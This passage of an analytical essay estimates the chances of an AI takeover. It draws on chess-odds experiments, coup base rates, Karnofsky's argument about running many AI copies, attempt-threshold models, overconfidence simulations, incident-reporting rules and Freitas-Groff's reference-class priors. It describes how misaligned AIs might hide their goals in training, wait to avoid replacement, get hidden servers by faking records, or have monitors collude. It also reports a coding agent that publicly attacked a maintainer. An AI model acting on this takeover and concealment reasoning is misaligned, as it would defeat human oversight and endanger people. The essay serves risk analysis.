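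But the stronger side needs enough resources to use its advantage. A reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played about 15 ordinary games beat the chess engine Leela after several attempts when it had no bishops or knights. With so few pieces, Leela had few ways to set a trap, and the reader could check each possible threat in turn. An AI confined to one data centre might be in a similar position.

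### What chess leaves out

Unlike chess, a struggle over control of the world would involve secrets, rules that change, and delays between deciding what to do and doing it.

Hidden information could help either side. An AI could conceal its aims and choose when to act, whereas Leela's opponent can see its handicap from the start of every game. One of titotal's readers argues that a superintelligence would keep the fight secret until it was certain to win. But people can keep secrets too, such as which computers they are monitoring or which apparent opportunities are traps, and an AI can't deduce everything it hasn't seen.

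The unknown rules could also help either side. Leela can work out exactly where every piece will be after any series of moves, while an AI facing a government would have to guess how officials would react. But Leela can't invent new pieces or get its opponent's pieces to change sides. titotal accepts that secrets, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side, and so thinks people would need much more than the equivalent of a queen. But people's advantage could also be far greater than in any chess game, because an AI caught early might face all the world's armed forces while still relying on people for electricity and computers.

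Physical delays limit the value of fast thinking. Suppose a plan takes ten months, one for thinking and nine for building and transporting things. An AI that thought infinitely fast would still need nine months. People would also have those months to think, so the AI's speed would be less of an advantage than in a cyberattack that was over in minutes, when people might not be able to respond at all.

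People who write about AI risk disagree about how much an AI would depend on human industry. Some expect power stations to stop within weeks if nobody maintained them, so an AI that attacked people too early would soon lose its electricity. Others reply that solar panels last for decades, and that a few remote-controlled robots could collect panels and chips from abandoned buildings and slowly build more robots. This disagreement matters a lot for the odds, because if the first group is right, the AI would need years of human cooperation before it could safely act alone.

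Chess players can also start a new game after losing. Xiong learned from his defeats, and titotal played about 50 games with an extra rook before winning one. People who lost control of the world to an AI probably wouldn't get a second chance, and an AI that failed might not either.

### Planning in an unpredictable world

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that intelligence helps less the further ahead one has to plan. They accept that AIs will outperform people in fields such as engineering, hacking and parts of science, where someone can judge work soon after it is finished. But the success of a company's or country's strategy depends on many people's reactions over many years. They think that beyond some point in the future, even a brilliant forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.

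Suppose that small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. An AI that measured today's weather a thousand times more precisely would gain only about 20 extra days of useful forecasts, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand.

Barak and Edelman also cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Men who became chief executives of large companies had scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with about 1.2 for doctors and 1 for economists. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, chief executives would come from the top 0.1 percent, about 3 standard deviations above average.

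These scores are weaker evidence than they look. In the same table, chief executives of companies with 10 to 24 employees scored about 0.4 standard deviations above average, and those at companies with 25 to 249 scored about 0.6, so leaders of larger companies scored higher. Like the figures for founders, the scores also cover only the human range.

A more basic reply is that an AI could succeed without predicting the distant future. Leela can't tell in advance which mistake its opponent will make, so it avoids simplifying the game and exploits whatever mistake comes. An AI could likewise gather money and allies, which would be useful in almost any future, and revise its plans every hour. A reader of the essay adds that an AI would need to find only one strategy that works, so showing that most elaborate strategies fail isn't enough.

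Barak and Edelman's argument about training has partly held up. If each step of a plan has a 10 percent chance of reaching a dead end, only about one attempt in 200 gets through 50 steps, so a system that learns only when the whole plan succeeds has very little to learn from. When they wrote, this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, had worked mainly in games. It has since worked well in coding and mathematics too, but success in those fields is quick to check.

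They argue more convincingly that an AI would face people with AI tools of their own, including ones built only for short tasks such as finding security holes. The chess matches support this. The organisers refused to pay prizes to anyone suspected of using a chess program, because even a modest one would make it easy to exploit an extra rook or queen. Similarly, titotal suggests that people working with a less intelligent AI they could control might defeat a far more intelligent one.

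The help would have to be trustworthy, though. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* points out that an AI with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to perform well in training, to keep its developers from changing that goal. Such a system could look like a safe short-term tool. Barak and Edelman mention that teams of humans and programs used to beat programs alone at chess, but that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since programs became much stronger, presumably because the human had nothing left to add. If that happened in defence, people would rely on their AIs to make decisions as well as carry them out.

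### Plans that nobody has thought of

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom would object to calculating a multiplier from human plans. In their view, a superior planner would find a different plan with its own success rate. In August 1945, a single aircraft destroyed a city with one bomb, though someone who studied earlier air raids would have concluded that it took hundreds of bombers.

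Bostrom lists several "superpowers" that an AI might develop, including hacking, technology research, social manipulation and strategy. Barak and Edelman reply that hacking and research are the work of engineers, who don't usually run countries. They also doubt that intelligence helps much with manipulation, since even a clever argument does little to persuade a dog to give up a bone. But people do control dogs by means other than argument, so the example is only partly reassuring.

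The atomic bomb also suggests a better reply to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Physicists understood the basic idea years before anyone could build a bomb, and turning it into a weapon took huge factories and a full-scale test. An AI with an equally surprising idea might need factories and tests as well, which would give people time to notice. Barak and Edelman similarly argue that if an AI's abilities depend mostly on computing power, an AI trying to improve itself would have to acquire more hardware, and rewriting its own code would bring only limited gains.

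These delays matter less for a plan that uses only existing equipment. A new way of breaking into computers doesn't require a factory, and neither does a new combination of familiar steps such as fraud, blackmail and bribery. The possibility of unknown plans is therefore a reason to use a wide range of multipliers for an AI, including some very large ones, though we can't infer from it how likely the large ones are.

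### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues that AIs could defeat humanity without being more intelligent than people. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Karnofsky calculates that the developer of the first human-level AI could use the computers that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year. The calculation uses another researcher's estimates and assumes that this AI arrives around 2036. That many copies would be more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, and equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

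These copies could earn money, rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on the same hardware. To avoid being switched off, they would need servers that people couldn't easily find or attack. They might get these servers by paying human allies to rent buildings, or by faking records so that a company believed its computers were doing ordinary work.

Karnofsky's conclusion could hold even if his calculation were far off. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing power as he assumes, there would still be several million copies, more than the number of people in the US armed forces. The calculation also gives a reason to doubt titotal's comparison with chess, in which people have an extra queen. Karnofsky expects companies to put AIs to work throughout the economy, perhaps including in factories and weapons, because it is profitable. People would then be giving away their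 advantage in resources before any conflict began.

The weak point in Karnofsky's argument is that he assumes the AIs would work together against people, in order to ask what would happen if they did. If half of them sided with people instead, the two halves would offset each other, and people would still have their own armies and power stations. The copies would also have to agree on a plan without the companies that ran them noticing. Copies of one model might agree easily because they would share the same goals, but systems from rival companies might have little reason to trust one another.

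Karnofsky's argument depends on how many AIs people run, how much control people give them, and whether those AIs would act together. It doesn't depend on how far beyond the human range extra intelligence remains useful, so Barak and Edelman's claim about diminishing returns does little to rebut it.

### Problems with answers that can be checked

In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so we know AI can go beyond the human range. We can't calculate an odds multiplier for these problems, because the human success rate was zero.

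These results count against the idea that the value of intelligence levels off just above the best humans. They also make Barak and Edelman's distinction between short-term and long-term work less clear. One of their readers objected that mathematics needs long-term plans too, since Richard Hamilton proposed a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman made it work.

But mathematics shares the advantages of the coding tasks that agents do best. A computer can check a formal proof, a wrong proof does no damage, and nobody is trying to make it fail. Searching copies of common software for security flaws has similar advantages, but winning over an army does not.

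Suppose a plan has four steps that must all work, each with a 50 percent chance of success. The plan succeeds about 6 percent of the time. If two of the steps are technical and a superintelligence makes them certain, but it is no better than people at the other two, the plan succeeds 25 percent of the time. Making half the steps certain has multiplied the odds of success by only 5, from 1:15 to 1:3.

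A superintelligence would probably also be better than people at the other two steps, and it would look for a plan that avoided those steps. How much it could raise its chances therefore depends on whether it could take control mainly through technical work or would still need people to trust it, obey it or fail to react in time.

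## When an AI would try, and how many tries there would be

Greater ability would improve an AI's chances and also affect when it chose to act. Like a coup plotter, an AI that weighs risks should try when its chance of success passes the attempt threshold, which depends on what it could gain, what it could lose and how well it would do without trying. There might be a single attempt that almost certainly succeeds if the threshold is high, or dozens that mostly fail if it is low.

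### What an AI has to lose

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, work out when an AI would hold back because its developers might catch it. In a simple version of their calculation, the AI values being caught at 0, taking over at 1, and continuing to behave well at d, between 0 and 1. The attempt threshold, the chance of success above which the AI would try to take over, is then d.

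Developers could try to raise that value. In one of Clymer and colleagues' examples, developers train an AI to care only about a score it can see. The score is 0.9 as long as nobody catches the AI misbehaving, rises towards 1 if it also finishes its task, and drops to 0 if somebody catches it. The AI can't get more than 1 from an attempt, so it would try only if its chance of success were above 90 percent.

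This depends on training producing an AI that cares only about the score. Clymer and colleagues point out that an AI might instead want to control a large part of the universe. Anything its developers could offer would then seem almost worthless to it, and a takeover would be worth trying even with a poor chance of success. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* expects misaligned AIs to place almost no value on the peaceful alternative, because their values would hardly overlap with ours.

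An AI that stays quiet also keeps the option of attacking later. Suppose an AI that cares only about taking over has a 30 percent chance of success now and would have a 60 percent chance in a year. If there is a 20 percent chance that its developers replace it before then, waiting gives it an overall chance of 48 percent, so it should wait. If the chance of replacement is 60 percent, waiting gives it only 24 percent, and it should act now.

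A patient AI that judged its chances accurately and felt no threat of replacement would wait until further delay no longer helped. Attempts by such AIs would be rare and would mostly succeed, so several years without an attempt would be weak evidence of safety. An AI whose developers were about to replace it would have little to lose and might try even if it would probably fail. Developers now release new models every few months, so the second case looks common. But an AI that expected its successor to share its goals could leave the attempt to the successor.

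The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that writers on AI risk often neglect these calculations because they imagine an AI that could take over very easily and in many ways. Such an AI can ignore the consequences of failure. With a 99 percent chance of success, it should try even if behaving well would give it 98 percent of what it wants. An AI with a 40 percent chance has a harder decision, which could depend on how much it minds being caught and whether it is willing to lie or kill along the way.

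### Why an AI might prefer to trade

Matthew Barnett, who also criticised the comparison with Cortés, thinks that even an AI able to defeat humanity would probably do better by working within the law. It could earn money, buy what it wants and campaign for legal rights. War would use up resources, and the AI would risk losing everything unless it was certain to win. Barnett adds that if people are easy to defeat, they are also little threat to the AI, so it gains little by defeating them.

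He expects AIs to compete with one another under laws that develop from today's, and he expects people to keep much of their property even after AIs become far more powerful. He tentatively puts the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at about 10 percent. Trade raises d in the threshold, so an AI that could get 70 percent of what it wants by trading would have no reason to attack with a 60 percent chance of success.

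A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* notes that many social scientists share the view of war behind this argument, which is that war usually costs more than a deal would if both sides are rational, well informed and able to negotiate. Suppose an AI and humanity are competing for resources worth 100, the AI has an 80 percent chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each side 10. The AI can expect 70 from fighting and humanity can expect 10, so both would be better off with any deal that gives the AI between 70 and 90.

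*Will AI and humanity go to war?* applies this kind of model to AIs with broadly human abilities and argues that two common causes of war are especially likely to arise. One is poor information, since an AI's capabilities are hard to measure and its workings hard to interpret. In the example above, if people wrongly thought the AI had only a 40 percent chance of winning, they would offer it at most 50. It would accept no less than 70, so there would be no deal.

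The other cause is that neither side can be sure the other will keep its promises. An AI growing stronger could demand more next year, and a government that let AIs become rich could later seize their wealth. An AI that expected its advantage over people to be temporary might therefore prefer to use it while it lasted.

Even a deal that held might leave people with very little. If the AI had a 99 percent chance of winning a war, and fighting would lose it only 1 percent of what was at stake, it would accept no less than 98 percent in a deal, leaving people at most 2 percent. For comparison, housing everyone on Earth at Bangladesh's population density would take about 5 percent of the world's land. Barnett's argument is a better reason to expect few violent attempts than to expect people to stay in charge.

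### How well AIs judge their chances

An AI that applies its threshold sensibly can still attack at the wrong time if it misjudges its chance of success. AIs have been badly overconfident in tests, although *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that an AI would judge its own prospects at least decently.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut offered language models nine programming contracts, one after another. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its code worked and lost $1 if it didn't, so accepting was worthwhile only if its chance of success was above 50 percent. They chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them. Every model overestimated its chances, but its decisions were roughly rational given those estimates. Some models, including several versions of Claude Sonnet, became much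 choosier after failing a few times and earned more as a result, though they remained overconfident.

The errors can be large. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks and then had each model review its own finished work:

| Model | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
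| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

These models are about a year old, and training can reduce the problem. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding a small agent for confidence estimates that matched its results. In text-based test environments, the agent learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, without getting worse at them. But this method needs many attempts with known outcomes, and an AI would have no past takeovers to learn from.

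### The most overconfident AI attacks first

Even if AIs were right on average about how much preparation they need, the first to attack might be badly wrong. titotal, whose chess experiments appear in the previous section, illustrates this with a simulation of a thousand hostile AIs secretly preparing to take over. Each one estimates how many years of preparation it needs for an 80 percent chance of victory, and attacks when that time is up. The correct answer is 10 years. The estimates follow a bell curve with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, so about two-thirds of the AIs guess between 8 and 12.

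The AI with the lowest guess attacks first. When titotal ran the simulation many times, the first attack most often came after about 3.8 years and never came close to year 10.

If F(x) is the chance that a single AI guesses less than x years, the chance that at least one of n AIs does so is

1 − (1 − F(x))^n

Only about 1 AI in 740 guesses less than 4 years. With a thousand AIs, the chance that at least one of them does is 74 percent. With ten it is about 1.3 percent, and with three about 0.4 percent. Statisticians call the lowest value in a sample, the second lowest and so on its order statistics, and the lowest tends to fall as the sample grows. The same formula gives these results for the first attack:

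| Hostile AIs | Median year | Middle 90 percent of cases | Chance that it comes in year 10 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 2.2 to 4.5 | Practically zero |
| 10 | 7.0 | 4.9 to 8.7 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 3 | 8.4 | 5.8 to 10.7 | 1 in 8 |

In a second version, developers release the AIs one after another over five years. As the models improve, the preparation time an AI needs falls from 10 years to 1, and the standard deviation of the AIs' guesses about that time falls from 3 years to 1. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years, and the median attacker acted 7.6 years too soon. The early AIs had a head start and were the worst at judging how long they needed.

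The results depend on each AI making its own mistakes, but Kaddour and colleagues' experiment suggests that AIs share many of them. Before any work began, the three models, from rival companies, all made the same prediction of success or failure for 87 percent of the tasks, and only 13 percent of these shared predictions were right. If all thousand AIs made exactly the same error, they would act as one AI, as likely to attack late as early. If half of the variance in their guesses came from a shared error, the typical first attack would come after about five and a half years.

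The AIs in the simulation also never revise their estimates. A real one might lower its estimate after a small theft or break-in failed, much as some of Barkan and colleagues' models became choosier. titotal's model doesn't include an early attacker's chance of winning. An AI that attacks after 4 years of preparation when it needed 10 is probably more likely to fail, but nobody knows by how much.

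### Reasons the first attack might come late

titotal accepts that the argument breaks down if an AI goes from harmless to unstoppable very quickly, because weaker AIs would have no time to attack first. titotal thinks such a jump is very unlikely, but a slower version of the simulation gives a similar result. Developers release AIs over 50 years, and the preparation time needed falls from 100 years to 1. The early AIs are still preparing when a much better one arrives, needs only a year, and attacks on time. When titotal changed the 100 years to 70, an overconfident early AI again attacked first. The outcome depends on how hard takeover is for the first AIs that want it, which nobody can measure.

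Very few AIs might also be capable of plotting. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, and if each had one hostile system, the figures for three or ten AIs would apply. titotal counts successive versions separately and suggests that GPT-8 might rebel too early and get its company shut down before anyone could build a more dangerous GPT-10.

AIs that could communicate might agree to wait, or stop the reckless ones from acting. titotal doubts that thousands of AIs with different training would trust one another, especially if a tenth of them were irrational, and adds that any one of them might gain a lot by betraying the others. Clymer and colleagues suggest encouraging such betrayals by rewarding "watchdog" AIs for proving that other AIs are plotting, and taking rewards away for false accusations. People would have to be able to check the accusations, and the watchdogs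 might join the plot. Carlsmith points out that even a monitor unable to take over by itself could help another AI by approving its dangerous actions.

Copies of the same model might cooperate more easily, though Carlsmith notes that each copy might want power for itself. If AIs did cooperate, there would be fewer separate plots, and the first attack would probably come later and be stronger.

Extreme caution could also delay an attempt. An AI that knew it tended to be overconfident might wait until it put its chance of success at 99.999 percent, and then it would probably win even if that estimate was somewhat too high. The models in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment tended to avoid risk. titotal replies that a single reckless AI is enough to cause an early attack. An AI with vast ambitions might accept a one-in-a-million chance of success, particularly if it expected people or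 a rival AI to destroy it soon.

An early attack would be useful as a warning shot only if people took it seriously. An AI that attacked early because it misjudged its chances might also be bad at attacking, and people might dismiss a chatbot's clumsy attempt to talk its way out of a laboratory. titotal thinks a series of increasingly dangerous attacks would convince them, and notes that the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security for decades. But people have seen the damage from ransomware for years and have not stopped it.

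### What repeated tries add up to

If a failed attempt doesn't change the next one's chance of success, the formula from the first section applies, and ten attempts with a 10 percent chance each give a 65 percent chance of at least one success.

At the other extreme, people might shut down every dangerous AI as soon as they caught one trying to take over. Let s be the chance that a try succeeds and c the chance that people catch it. Otherwise it fails unnoticed, and the same AI or another can try again. The chance that the series ends in a takeover is

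s + (1 − s − c)s + (1 − s − c)²s + … = s/(s + c)

If each try has a 5 percent chance of succeeding and a 45 percent chance of being caught, the other half of tries fail unnoticed. Assuming that only an unnoticed failure leaves room for another try, the first try adds 5 percentage points to the total risk, the second 2.5, the third 1.25 and so on. The total never exceeds 10 percent, however many AIs are willing to try. If people caught only 5 percent of tries, the total could approach 50 percent.

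Real attempts would probably fit neither assumption. They wouldn't be independent, because successive attackers would face many of the same defences. Suppose the defences are equally likely to be strong enough to stop every try or weak enough to give each try a 20 percent chance. The average is still 10 percent per try, but the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 45 percent, compared with 65 percent if the tries were independent. One failed attack could also set off others, as titotal expects, because the remaining hostile AIs would want to act before people tightened security. People would then have little time to learn from the first attack.

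Catching an AI probably wouldn't end the series cleanly either. One company might withdraw its model while rivals in other countries carried on. If only a fraction e of the tries that people catch lead them to stop all further attempts, the formula becomes

s/(s + e × c)

With the same 5 and 45 percent, and e at one in five, the total risk rises from 10 to about 36 percent.

### How people respond to smaller incidents

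Nobody has yet had to respond to an AI's attempt to take over the world, so we can't measure e directly. Smaller incidents give some idea of how people might react. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,705 entries from three databases of AI incidents and classified the reported responses in 6,893 of them. Companies withdrew features or paid compensation, victims sued, and regulators issued orders and fines. Some companies denied responsibility.

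One of the stronger responses came in 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month, but it remained available elsewhere. The study relies on media reports and doesn't establish whether the responses worked, or whether companies always did what they announced.

Reporting rules may miss failures that do no visible damage. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models, mostly require companies to report an incident only after it causes harm. Under SB 53, for example, the unauthorised copying of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The one exception that matters for takeover is that a developer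 must report a model that uses deception to get around the developer's controls, even if nobody is hurt.

The same study applied its own criteria for international action to ten incidents. In one, a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage, and Anthropic detected and disrupted the operation. In another, an AI coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its proposed change. Nobody has identified the agent's operator or the model behind it, so nobody knew which system to withdraw.

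Gomez and colleagues also point out that developers usually see the danger first and have the least incentive to report it. International aviation rules require investigations of near misses, but as of April 2026 no binding AI law required companies even to report them. EU rules require banks to count computer failures with the same cause together, but SB 53 treats each incident separately, so a series of small, failed takeover attempts could look like unrelated bugs. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that organisations define and classify incidents differently, which makes incidents harder to compare and learn from.

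Planning for a larger incident also seems to be at an early stage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists research questions, including what might serve as a warning shot, what emergency plans governments and AI companies should have, and how a warning could lead to useful changes. An attack that killed thousands of people would be much harder to ignore than a coding agent's insults, so e may be higher than the response to small incidents suggests. But an attempt that failed quietly inside one company would be much easier to dismiss than such an attack.

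## From reference classes to an estimate

All the formulas for repeated tries depend on the chance that a single try succeeds. Estimates from the records include 50 percent for launched coups, 29 percent for coups led by combat officers, and perhaps 20 percent for expeditions to the Americas. An AI's attempt would resemble each of these. It would also be a very long computer task, a new technology going wrong, and a conflict between a more capable kind of agent and a less capable one. Any event belongs to many classes, and their success rates can differ enormously, which philosophers call the reference class problem.

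The blogger Scott Alexander gives an extreme example in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as new as AI, and that people should go ahead with it. Alexander asks whether a low base rate could support going ahead. People have made about a hundred major inventions since farming began and none killed everyone, which suggests a base rate of about 0 percent. But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests a base rate of about 100 percent.

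Both figures are weaker than they look. If an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be left to list it. Even if each of the hundred inventions had carried a 1 percent risk of doing so, people would have had a 37 percent chance of surviving them all. A changing climate probably killed off several of the earlier human species, and others may have evolved into their successors. Alexander doesn't rely on either number. People on the forum LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", and Alexander argues that choosing between base rates takes as much argument as any other approach to the question.

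### When past cases are a good guide

In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky tries to say when forecasters can trust base rates. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished 1 day before, which is also when they said they had finished similar work in the past. Yudkowsky compares the next essay to another ball from a barrel that has produced many similar balls. A forecaster can safely use the students' past record and ignore their reasons for thinking this time will be different.

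Yudkowsky sees no set of similar past cases to which an AI that improves itself belongs. The economist Robin Hanson grouped it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought faster growth. He predicted that the next such change would make the economy double every week or two. Someone else grouped it with prophecies of a new world, which have supposedly always failed. Yudkowsky's own choice would be the origin of life and the start of human design. Whatever happens, people will be able to say afterwards that it resembled one of these classes and not the others.

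Hanson answered in the comments that he had considered many other arguments and had never tried to end the discussion. He also thinks the inside and outside views differ only in degree, because every forecast leaves out detail. "Intelligence" and "self-improving" are simplifications too, and Hanson wants people who forecast with them to show how well such concepts have worked before. The demand is fair, but nobody in the debate about takeover has really met it.

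Yudkowsky advises listing the past events without their labels and seeing how much we can still learn from them. Without its label, the record of coups shows only that soldiers and politicians often tried to remove their country's leader, and that about half of them held power for at least a week. This helps in forecasting the next coup attempt, but much less in forecasting what software with no troops would achieve. Calling both "takeovers" obscures some of the difference between them.

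Daniel Kokotajlo, whose study of the conquistadors appears above, makes a related complaint in *Taboo "Outside View"*. People use "outside view" to mean extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, or distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. The research in favour of the outside view mostly concerns reference classes, so the other methods get undeserved credit from sharing the name. Kokotajlo recommends dropping the phrase and naming the method.

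Some reviewers thought this went too far. One agreed that people should say more precisely what they mean, but saw no need to drop a useful term just because others misuse it. Another still finds it helpful to distinguish arguments about patterns in past cases from arguments about how something works.

Kokotajlo also separates reference classes from analogies, which can have fewer cases and a looser resemblance. By this standard, past coups are a reference class for the next coup but only an analogy for an AI takeover. Kokotajlo's own three conquistadors are an analogy too. Since managers so often exaggerate how unusual their projects are, a loose resemblance isn't a good reason to ignore the records. But the 50 percent success rate of coups doesn't measure an AI's chances.

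### Freitas-Groff's survey of classes

A forecaster can average many reference classes instead of defending one. Zach Freitas-Groff did this in 2023 in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, which seems to be the first attempt of its kind for superhuman AI. He estimates two priors, which are starting estimates that a forecaster then adjusts for more specific arguments. The first is the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070, and the second is the share of the resources now available to humans that AI will control.

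There are six classes:

- Newly capable species, including humans and invasive mammals
- Other threats that people say could cause extinction, such as asteroids, supernovas and biological weapons
- Governments and companies, which combine many minds and so may count as more intelligent than a single person
- Earlier inventions
- Existing AI systems
- Product defects, such as faults that lead to car recalls

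Freitas-Groff starts from equal weights, then lowers the weight of estimates that largely repeat one another and sometimes raises the weight of a class that seems especially relevant. Newly capable species get the most weight, followed by other extinction threats, and the remaining classes get far less.

The results vary widely. Depending on how one combines the classes, the chance of extinction by 2070 lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, and the share of resources under AI control lies between 5 and 60 percent. These are the averages for a fifty-year period, by two methods:

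| Class | Extinction, arithmetic mean | Extinction, geometric mean | Control, arithmetic mean | Control, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | 6.69% | 0.524% | 5.99% | 0.0141% |
| Other extinction threats | 0.00539% | 0.000365% | | |
| Governments and companies | | | 20% | 29.4% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.94% | 2.78% | 13.7% | 9.17% |
| Existing AI systems | 0.0718% | 0.139% | 30.5% | 55.8% |
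| Product defects | 2.29% | 0.0645% | | |
| All classes, weighted | 3.75% | 0.032% | 15.7% | 25.8% |

The reference class problem also arises within each row. For newly capable species, the highest estimate of extinction is 67 percent, the share of large-mammal genera that Freitas-Groff counts as dying out soon after humans arrived. Among the four genera of great apes, only humans are known to have caused such extinctions, so averaging the same losses over all four gives about 17 percent. Averaging them over all 72 primate genera gives 0.9 percent.

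The estimate also depends on how fast an AI would act. Humans took thousands of years to wipe out the mammoths and other large animals, and at that speed an AI would cause no extinctions in its first fifty years. But an AI could move much faster, since it might soon perform as many computations as all the humans who lived before those extinctions. Freitas-Groff gives the two possibilities equal weight, which roughly halves the estimates taken from human history.

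For inventions, Freitas-Groff needs a way to estimate the risk of something that has never happened. The method starts from a standard assumption about unknown probabilities, the Jeffreys prior. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, it gives the next one a chance of

1/(2n + 2)

The estimate depends on how one counts inventions. Grouping them into nine broad categories gives 5 percent, while counting 81 separate inventions gives 0.6 percent. For Alexander's hundred major inventions, the formula gives about 0.5 percent, so even a perfect safety record doesn't reduce the estimate to zero. Freitas-Groff suspects this method overestimates the risk of extinction because it ignores other evidence, such as how long humans have already survived.

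### How the averaging rule changes the answer

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. To get the geometric mean, Freitas-Groff converts each chance into odds, multiplies the odds together and takes the appropriate root. If one class gives a 10 percent chance and another gives 0.1 percent, the arithmetic mean is about 5 percent and the geometric mean about 1 percent. If the second figure is 0.0001 percent instead, the arithmetic mean is still about 5 percent, but the geometric mean falls to 0.03 percent.

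This is why the estimate for newly capable species is 6.69 percent by one rule and 0.524 percent by the other. For all the classes together, the two results differ by a factor of more than 100. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next lowest figure.

The geometric mean is a reasonable way to combine estimates when several people measure the same quantity and each may be wrong by some factor. Reference classes are more like rival answers, each weighted by how likely it is to be the right guide, so the laws of probability imply using the arithmetic mean. The arithmetic mean's drawback is that a single high estimate can account for most of the result.

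Freitas-Groff calls the work rough, and some of its numbers can't be right. The estimates of how much of the economy AI will control run from 34.3 to 69.3 percent, but the document gives their arithmetic mean as 30.5 percent, which is below all of them. The geometric mean for existing AI systems causing extinction is higher than every estimate that went into it. A later part of the document also gives 8.24 and 0.907 percent for newly capable species. The broad range is therefore more useful than any single figure within it.

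Freitas-Groff still thinks the exercise has some advantages over reference class tennis. It shows which classes a forecaster must rely on to get a high or low estimate, and the high estimates for extinction come largely from what humans did to other animals. Most of the classes don't support a chance of extinction above one half.

None of these figures is a success rate per attempt, because they cover everything AI might do by 2070, whether or not any AI tries to take over. Suppose the overall chance of a takeover is 4 percent, and the chance that any AI tries is only 10 percent. Then if some AI does try, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 40 percent. Someone could therefore accept Freitas-Groff's low priors and still expect a determined AI to have a good chance of winning.

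The figures for control are even less like a success rate. They mix shares of resources with probabilities, and one comes from government spending as a share of the US economy. An AI could run a fifth of the economy on its owners' instructions without anyone losing power to it. Freitas-Groff accepts that AI control in this broad sense could be good for people.

### Forecasters who start from different classes

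The choice of reference class also divides people who have argued about it for weeks. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about the danger from AI. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions) and two experts in the field. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by the study's funder and people in the effective altruism movement.

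In the study reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), sceptics and concerned participants had eight weeks to read, make forecasts and argue online and in video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

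Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, so humanity was unlikely to die out soon. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after more intelligent species, such as humans, arrived. These starting points are close to Alexander's two classes. The odds implied by the final forecasts differ by a factor of about 200, far more than any advantage measured in the records of coups or founders.

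The concerned participants were also readier to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. The researchers looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and might bring the two sides together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, the answer would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap.

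The gap does not fairly represent informed opinion, because the institute chose participants who disagreed. They were also forecasting existential catastrophe rather than takeover. In this study, existential catastrophe means extinction, or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for at least a million years. This definition excludes a permanent AI takeover that keeps billions of people alive in comfort.

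The two sides were much closer over a longer period. For a set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery, the median estimate was 30 percent among sceptics and 40 percent among the concerned. Both groups also estimated when AI would replace humans as the main influence on the future, with a lead over humans like the one humans had over other animals in 2023. The median was 2450 among sceptics and 2045 among the concerned. A large part of the disagreement was therefore about when AI would become that powerful.

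### What faster progress would change

AI progress has tended to outpace forecasts. Alexander writes in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that progress after 2017 was faster than most people had predicted, and by March 2026 Cotra had concluded that a forecast made in January was much too low.

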